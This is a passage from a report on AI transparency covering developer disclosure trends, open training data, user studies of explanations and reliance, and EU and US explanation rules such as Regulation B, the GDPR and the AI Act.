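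The decline is clearest where companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The 2025 edition of the Index was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its figures, so the Index doesn't yet cover any later changes in what these companies disclose.

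In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators, all taken from the 2025 Index, to 41 releases from 17 model families. They looked only at pre-training. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's models went from 6 points to 3, and Meta's Llama models went from 10 to 6 and then to 8. The report on the first Llama named its data sources and the share of each, which none of the later reports in the comparison did.

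Documentation can also get worse in some areas without changing the total score. Two successive releases of OLMo, a model from the research institute Ai2, both scored 17, but the later one had gained three points and lost three others. For example, it no longer sufficiently documented the amount of computing power used in the final training run. The figure in the older report describes a different model.

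Islam and Zaman chose the models themselves, and an AI model did the first round of coding. Both authors then checked every entry, but the second author saw the existing scores, so we don't know how often two independent coders would agree. Their results fit the comparison of the nine companies. Disclosure has got somewhat worse overall, with large differences between developers, and a new release often comes with less documentation than the one before.

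### Models with open training data

A few developers publish almost everything. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) calls a model fully open, or fully transparent, if its developer releases the parameters, all or most of the training data, and the code used to process the data and train the model. Examples are OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus. Such models are exceptions even among those called open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

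In the study by Islam and Zaman, the 14 fully open releases scored 14 to 18 out of 24, while the 27 open-weight releases scored 1 to 10. Part of this gap results from the method, because access to data and code counted towards both the classification and the score. The results of *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, are consistent with this gap. It scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, and the larger version of Apertus came first with 38 of 42 points, compared with an average of 26.9.

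But none of the 14 fully open releases earned the point for stating which languages made up its training data, and only three did for stating the subject areas. Anyone with enough computing power could use a program to identify the languages in the published text, but no program could reliably recover the writers' ages or where they grew up. So the Glasgow clinic would still need a data statement even if its supplier published every training message.

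Open training data allow people to search for specific things. A researcher can check whether the data include an exam question, or count how often the text refers to a professor as "he". A novelist can find out whether the developer used her book.

Ai2's OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, starts from a model's answer instead. It finds passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, selects long and unusual ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them. This takes only seconds, even though the data contain trillions of tokens, because the developers built an index that lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. A program can find a phrase in this index by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for four trillion positions.

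### Why a match is not a cause

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932", and OLMoTrace finds this sentence on a local newspaper's website. The newspaper may not be the model's main source, because the training data may contain the same fact in 5,000 other documents, each worded differently. OLMoTrace would show none of these because it looks only for exact matches. In that case, the model would almost certainly have given the same date even if the developer had left the newspaper page out. The documents that contributed most could even be in another language.

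To test whether the page had an effect, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Retraining is expensive, and the test, like removing passages from a prompt, misses the joint effect of many documents that state the same fact.

The longer and rarer the match between a model's output and a training document, the more likely it is that the model learned the words from that document. Thousands of writers have used "opened to traffic in", so finding that phrase in a document doesn't show that the model learned it there. If a model reproduces 200 consecutive words of a novel in its training data, memorisation is by far the best explanation. But a model may also paraphrase its source, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that it produced an idea independently.

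Any such search also assumes that the developer trained the model on the data it published. Zingg and colleagues point out that users can't verify this. With ordinary software, a user can often rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result is identical. But training a large model twice on the same data gives different parameters, and very few organisations could afford to retrain one. Researchers have developed methods for verifying training that work on models with about a billion parameters, but these are not yet practical for the largest models.

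The published data may also be incomplete. Developers often train on text written by another model, whose own training data may be secret. Some publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change or disappear. A developer who published false data would risk exposure, which may encourage honesty. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge this argument but warn that it can give users a false sense of security.

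### Reasons for withholding information

Companies that withhold information most often say that disclosing it would help their competitors. Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators. Google said that the amount of computing power it used, together with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, could help others work out its approach.

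Wan and colleagues note that market conditions don't force companies to be secretive, since IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model while Mistral earned none. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about the data behind a model. The model whose costs it disclosed took about $10 million to build, so IBM may have had less to lose than a company that has spent far more. Google's argument is plausible for exact technical figures in combination, but weak for facts a competitor could hardly use, such as the share of Welsh in the training data or whether the data included the test questions.

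Google also gives security as a reason. Attackers who know where a developer gets its data could plant texts there to influence the model, which is called data poisoning. Zingg and colleagues agree that openness can help attackers. In ordinary software, openness also helps defenders, because many people can look for faults and the developer can correct them. A language model's faults are harder to find by inspection, and its developer has no simple, reliable way to repair them. But the risk depends on the level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, evidently think that some disclosure about security is safe, since they described how they protect their parameters from theft in enough detail to earn the point.

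Copyright gives developers a strong motive to keep their training data secret. Much of the text on the web is under copyright, and if developers publish the data, authors can search it for their own work and sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data.

Secrecy about training data may protect a company from lawsuits, but that is a poor justification to anyone else. If courts decide that training on copyrighted text is lawful, developers will have much less to fear from disclosure, and if they decide that it is unlawful, secrecy will have kept authors from learning that they had a claim. Developers can fairly reply that even unfounded lawsuits are expensive, and that companies that publish their data bear this risk while secretive competitors avoid it. Requiring all developers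 to publish would remove that disadvantage, and European Union law now requires them to publish at least a summary of their training data.

Privacy is the best reason for not publishing the training text itself. Data from the web contain names, addresses and medical details, and a searchable copy would make them easier to find. Yet keeping the text secret doesn't fully protect the people in it. Islam and Zaman cite researchers who recovered training examples from a model's output, some of them containing personal information.

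Privacy doesn't justify withholding summaries either. The Glasgow clinic needed to know what share of the writers were over 65, but it didn't need to see what they had written. A summary of a very small group could still identify someone, for instance if only one of six annotators was over 60, but the compilers could avoid this by using broader categories. If a summary isn't enough, a developer can let an auditor examine the data without publishing them. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that gives outsiders such access.

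## Does transparency help the people who use a system?

Model cards and data statements are of little use to people who misunderstand them. Saxon, Levy and colleagues tried to measure how clearly developers describe language systems and how lay readers respond in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021). They took 55 abstracts from conference papers about systems for the general public, such as translation tools, news readers and language-learning games. Four doctoral students in the field rated how well each abstract explained the system's task, its function (its components and how they work) and its data (what it takes in, produces and stores).

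Expert ratings are expensive, so the researchers also designed automatic measures. One estimates how plain the wording of an abstract is:

plainness = Σ log(p_general(t) / p_academic(t))

The sum runs over the tokens t of the abstract. p_general is each token's probability under ordinary GPT-2, and p_academic is its probability under a copy of GPT-2 trained further on computer science papers. A token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score. Two other measures estimate how much of the full paper someone could reconstruct from the abstract. The first uses GPT-2 to generate a version of the paper from the abstract, and the score is the share of the paper's three-word sequences that this version reproduces, with rare sequences counting more. The second uses BERT to find the closest match in the abstract to each sentence of the paper.

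Plainness had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' ratings for task, and the generation measure had correlations of 0.31 with their ratings for function and 0.28 for data. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so the measures might help to compare large collections of descriptions but can't grade a single one. Saxon and colleagues consider them a valid substitute for expert opinion, which seems too generous.

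Ten crowd workers also read each abstract. When the experts thought an abstract explained the task well, the workers tended to say they understood both the task (a correlation of 0.49) and how the system worked (0.40). The experts' ratings for function had no significant relation to either answer. A clear account of what a system is for may therefore give readers the impression that they know how it works. The researchers point out that someone can describe the problem of translating French into Arabic in detail without mentioning attention mechanisms.

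The researchers also asked whether too much information confuses readers, as an earlier paper had suggested. They hid the abstract and asked the workers which phrases had appeared in it. This tests memory more than understanding, and the results tables include no figures for it, so the question remains open. There is some evidence, however, that detail conflicts with readability. Abstracts that matched more of the paper's sentences tended to be less plain (−0.33), although the generation measure showed no such relation.

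### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people's understanding of a model more directly by asking them to predict its output. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that classified sentences from film reviews, and others with one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000.

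In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers chose cases in which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so anyone who judged the reviews correctly instead of predicting the model's output would score 50 per cent.

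Without explanations, participants predicted 63 per cent of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71 per cent for the personal records. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points for the records but by only one point for the reviews, with a margin of error of almost ten points either way. A method that shows the most similar known example improved predictions for altered inputs by 9.5 points. No other change was statistically significant, including those for a combination of four methods. With 20 comparisons, about one should reach significance by chance, so the two significant improvements need repeating. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out that the other methods help.

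In one example where the explanation failed to help, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as favourable. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the rating to unfavourable. LIME had given all three original words small weights, so participants had no reason to expect the change.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings didn't predict whether participants would get the next answer right, so a developer who only asks users whether they like an explanation may choose one that doesn't help them.

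### Knowing when to follow advice

Most users need to decide whether to accept a system's output. They don't need to predict it, because they can see it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Suppose an editor labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative with the help of a program that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the 80 correct labels and rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect ones, so she gets 72 + 10 = 82 reviews right. With explanations, she finds the program more convincing. She accepts 76 of the correct labels but rejects only 6 of the incorrect ones, so she gets 76 + 6 = 82 right. Her accuracy is the same, but she misses 14 of the program's errors instead of 10.

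If the program were right 98 times out of 100, an explanation that persuaded her to agree every time would raise her accuracy to 98 per cent, but she would no longer catch any errors. Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

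Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge 50 beer reviews, judge 50 book reviews or answer 20 questions from a law school admission test, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a person. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

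For beer reviews, the workers alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the workers saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks. They tended to make workers more accurate when the model was right and, for beer reviews and law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

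The researchers also tried showing evidence for both labels whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. To benefit from doubting the model, they had to find the right answer themselves.

### Explanations or documents

Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than highlighted words. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared such explanations with passages that a search engine might return. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each condition, to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which had the same passages and was right about 78 per cent of the claims.

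| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when the model was right (%) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Model's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Model's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people were right 74 per cent of the time with explanations, 73 per cent with passages and 59 per cent with neither. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But people who read explanations would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model, and they did worse than chance when the model was wrong. With both explanations and passages, people took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than with either alone.

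### Sources in chatbots

Many chatbots now link to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these links with 308 people, who each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two columns of figures and assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate chatbot.

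| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when Theta was right (%) | Accuracy when Theta was wrong (%) | Overall if Theta were right 90% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 74.2 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. If a chatbot is usually right, though, explanations would still raise average accuracy more than sources would, because agreeing with the chatbot is usually correct. A developer who looks only at average accuracy might not notice that users had become worse at catching errors.

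The figures for when Theta was wrong are low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some chatbots' links. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Those who did were right more often when Theta was wrong (37 per cent against 24), but they may already have been more careful.

Several participants said that a link can make an answer look reliable even if it isn't opened. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), crowd workers gave a chatbot's statements an average accuracy rating of 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with program code and 0.93 with neither. These ratings measure how accurate the statements seemed, not whether the citations helped anyone find errors.

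A reasoning model's chain of thought can also serve as an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61 per cent of the right answers and about 53 per cent of the wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). With the full chain of thought, they accepted 76 per cent of the right answers and 55 per cent of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against the answer, the figures were 68 and 47 per cent.

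People judged answers correctly 60.4 per cent of the time whether they read the two-sided arguments or the chain of thought, compared with 53.8 per cent when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a sharper contrast than these figures support. With 25 people per condition, even the gain over the answer alone could be due to chance. People who read the chain of thought did accept more wrong answers, though, while people who read both sides rejected more right ones.

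### Stating uncertainty

A system can also show users how likely it is to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. If a calibrated model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent, a user who accepts them all will be right about 75 times (45 + 30). If she can answer such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time herself, she can accept the confident answers and work out the others, and she will be right about 80 times (45 + 35) without needing to know how the model works.

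But she can't tell from the confidence scores which 20 of the doubtful answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions. They also cite evidence that language models are often overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the classifier's original scores were poorly calibrated too, and the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone.

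Results for chatbots are mixed. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for checking answers about research papers, one laboratory study found that expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance, and another found that highlighting based on confidence helped users catch errors. In a third, marking uncertain tokens also reduced overreliance, but it often slowed users down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Overreliance can fall without reliance becoming more appropriate, because a user who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

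### Why the results differ

How much an explanation helps readers depends largely on whether it contains something they can check. One claim in a study by Si and colleagues was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. Readers could see the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. Such contradictions were the most common reason people rejected a wrong explanation.

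Kim and colleagues saw the same effect. One of Theta's explanations put over two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were right 30 per cent of the time when an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 17 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. A system that wrote better explanations might also make its errors harder to notice, by removing the contradictions without correcting the answers.

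A reader's knowledge matters for the same reason. In the book-review task used by Bansal and colleagues, most people could recognise most of the model's mistakes unaided. This was the only task where highlighting the evidence for the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was wrong, by 5 per cent. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could not solve, and report that chains of thought and their summaries were most useful for problems that participants found familiar.

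Whether presenting both sides helps depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 when it was right. With effects of this size, they improve average accuracy only if the model is right less than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that. The answers shown by Palod and colleagues were right only half the time, which may explain why two-sided arguments did better in their study.

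Knowledge of language models also affects how people interpret an explanation. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many, especially those who knew little about such models, took the reasons it gave as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Three participants, all with extensive knowledge of the technology, firmly rejected this view. The experiments on decisions can't show whether such explanations are faithful, since they measure only how well users perform.

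### Lay people and professionals

These experiments may understate how much explanations help, because most participants were lay people paid a few dollars to answer questions that didn't matter to them. They had little reason to read carefully and no time to learn when the system tended to fail. Kim and colleagues also asked participants not to search the internet. The setting also affected how often people opened sources. The 16 people who thought aloud as they worked did so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment. People who care about the answer may therefore benefit more from sources than the online participants did.

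The available evidence doesn't show that explanations help professionals notice errors that lay people miss, though their greater knowledge of the subject might make this possible. In one earlier study reviewed by Bansal and colleagues, anaesthetists predicted whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They were scored on the probability of ranking a patient who would have this problem above one who would not. The doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with a model's predictions and explanations, while the model alone scored 0.81. The system clearly helped them, but they received the predictions and explanations together, so these figures don't show what the explanations contributed.

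Explanations may mislead technical experts too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

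## What do the rules of regulated sectors require?

The law sometimes requires lenders, hospitals and developers to explain their systems, whether or not the explanations help anyone. The duties vary widely. A company can tell a customer in one sentence that she is talking to a chatbot, while the instructions for a medical system may fill a manual, but neither gives the reasons for a particular decision.

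The table covers the main rules in the European Union and the United States as they stood in early October 2026. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work.

| Rule | Who informs whom | What they provide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs the public | Notice of a chatbot or AI-generated content | At first contact, since 2 August 2026 |
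| AI Act, Article 53 | Model provider informs regulators, firms that build on the model, and the public | Documentation and a summary of training content | From release, since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | Instructions for use | With the system, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs the affected person | Reasons for one decision | On request after the decision, start date unclear |
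| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation that made the automated decision informs the person | Explanation of how it used the person's data | On request, normally within a month |
| US Regulation B | Lender informs applicant | Principal reasons for refusing credit | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request |
| US guidance on model risk | Bank staff inform managers and supervisors | Internal documentation | While the bank uses the model |
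| US rule on clinical decision support | Software developer informs clinician | Basis for a recommendation | With the software and its recommendations |

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, the current rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can't just write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. According to the law firm Venable (2023), a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", even though the official sample form has the vaguer "insufficient credit references".

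Suppose a lender gives applicants points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 600. One applicant gets 570. With invented figures, her result might look like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 170 | 150 | 205 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 80 | 120 | 130 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 110 | 115 |
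| Recent credit applications | 100 | 115 | 120 |
| Debt relative to income | 130 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 570 | 605 | 695 |

The lender now has to turn these points into reasons. The CFPB accepts two methods in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the rule. One is to compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. She is 40 points behind them on the share of credit limits in use, 20 on the length of her credit history and 15 on recent applications, and ahead on the other two factors. The notice could therefore read: "We cannot approve your application. Principal reasons: proportion of credit limits in use; length of credit history; number of recent credit applications."

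The other method is to compare her with all applicants. The three largest gaps are then 50 points for credit limits, 35 for her payment record and 25 for the length of her history, so a notice with three reasons would include her payment record and leave out her recent applications. The lender may use either method, so the same refusal by the same model can come with different reasons. One of those reasons may be a payment record better than those of many people the lender accepts.

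Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell her the points, the pass mark, or how far she would have to reduce her borrowing. The lender also doesn't have to say in which direction a factor counted. For example, the instructions for the sample forms let it write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still carried these instructions at its last check for updates on 24 August 2026.

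In a points system like this one, the gaps are also the Shapley values of the factors if a missing factor counts as average. The two methods then differ only in their baseline. A lender that uses a neural network has to estimate the contributions, for instance with SHAP, and different estimation methods can select different reasons. The commentary allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the first two. This condition is hard to apply to a model that has no points to compare.

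The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender may be unable to validate the approximation if the model is hard to interpret. On this view, a lender shouldn't use a model to refuse credit if it can't find out the reasons for its decisions.

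The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center. This removed the bureau's interpretation, but the regulation still applies and has no exception for complex models, so a lender that gives no specific reasons still breaks the rule. It is less clear how closely reasons must match the model when they come from an approximation of it.

The reason a lender gives can be accurate and still puzzle the applicant. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) noted that some lenders use consumer surveillance data that may have no intuitive connection to whether a person will repay a loan. Under the commentary, a lender that counted the age of an applicant's car against her must disclose this even if she can't see the connection, but the lender doesn't have to explain it.

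### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

In the EU, the applicant could ask for more, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful", and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the phrase in case C-203/22.

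The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, but did not settle what it had to provide. A court in Vienna therefore put that question to the Court of Justice.

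In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that had assessed CK's credit automatically had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

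The Court suggested that an organisation might meet this standard by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender in the example could write: "You were using 85 per cent of your credit limits. If you had been using 40 per cent, you would have received 120 points for this factor instead of 80, and your total would have been 610, which would have been enough." An applicant could act on this, whereas she learns from the American notice only that the factor mattered. If her bank had reported the 85 per cent by mistake, she would also know that the mistake was the reason she was refused the loan.

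Companies often argue that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state can't settle the matter in advance. In *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, Antunes (2025) concludes that laws treating trade secrets as an automatic shield need revision. A company may still be able to keep the exact weights from applicants, because the Court asked for an explanation rather than the formula, but it can't refuse to explain simply because the formula is secret.

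A firm can't avoid these duties by having another company calculate the score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. The GDPR right is less certain if a loan officer considers the score together with an interview and other documents and reaches her own conclusion.

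### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases because it can apply even when the computer doesn't decide alone. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

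According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a loan officer writes: "We considered your credit score, your income and your interview. Your score was below our usual limit, and your income was not high enough to make up for this." She has described the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was low. The wording doesn't settle whether she has to explain this too, though a court might decide that she does.

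*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The ruling on the GDPR favours a similar reading, although it concerns a different law. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the article is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR right.

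It is also unclear when the right begins. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act and postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the sections that classify these systems and set duties for their providers and deployers, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a copy made before the amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Read literally, the amended Act keeps this date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

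The right to an explanation may not cover older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. The one exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If this limit extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, a bank could keep using an unchanged system without owing anyone an explanation under that article, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

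Article 13 covers transparency to deployers, not to the people affected by a system. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*). They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. When appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. If the Glasgow clinic were in the EU and its program counted as high-risk, the clinic could use this information to find out how often the program misjudges messages from patients over 65.

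The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, identifies the passages of the article for which explanation techniques are useful. One passage requires the instructions to describe any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable", and the Act doesn't specify when that is. If deployers can use the output appropriately without such features, the provider of an opaque model might argue that its system has none to describe.

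These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices belong to the second group. The details for devices may still change, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit duties such as those in Article 13 for these products.

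### Notices and published documentation

Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. For systems on the market before that date, the European Union extended the deadline for marking to 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by the law firm COBALT, reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

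Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that a machine generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that lets a program write its council reports must therefore tell its readers, unless an editor checks and takes responsibility for every report. In either case, the newspaper doesn't have to explain how the program chose what to report.

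Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, including large language models. The July amendments left it unchanged, and readers can check this in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model and give this documentation to regulators on request. It must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, but providers don't have to publish any of this.

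Providers must give firms that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The public is entitled only to a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, based on an official template. According to the Act's recitals, the opening passages that state its reasons, this summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. A novelist may learn from it that the developer used large collections of books, but not necessarily whether they included hers. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

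### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors also issued guidance in 2011 on managing model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. They asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. A bank could easily provide this for the points system above, but for a large neural network it could describe little beyond the design and the tests.

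On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced this guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they rescinded, including a 1997 guide on examining credit scoring models. The OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), so a model whose errors would be costly should receive closer attention than one that matters little. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

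The new guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), though it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Large language models therefore fall outside it. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* adds that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Under Regulation B, a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must still give refused applicants its principal reasons, even though the guidance doesn't explain how to document or validate that model.

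### Software that advises clinicians

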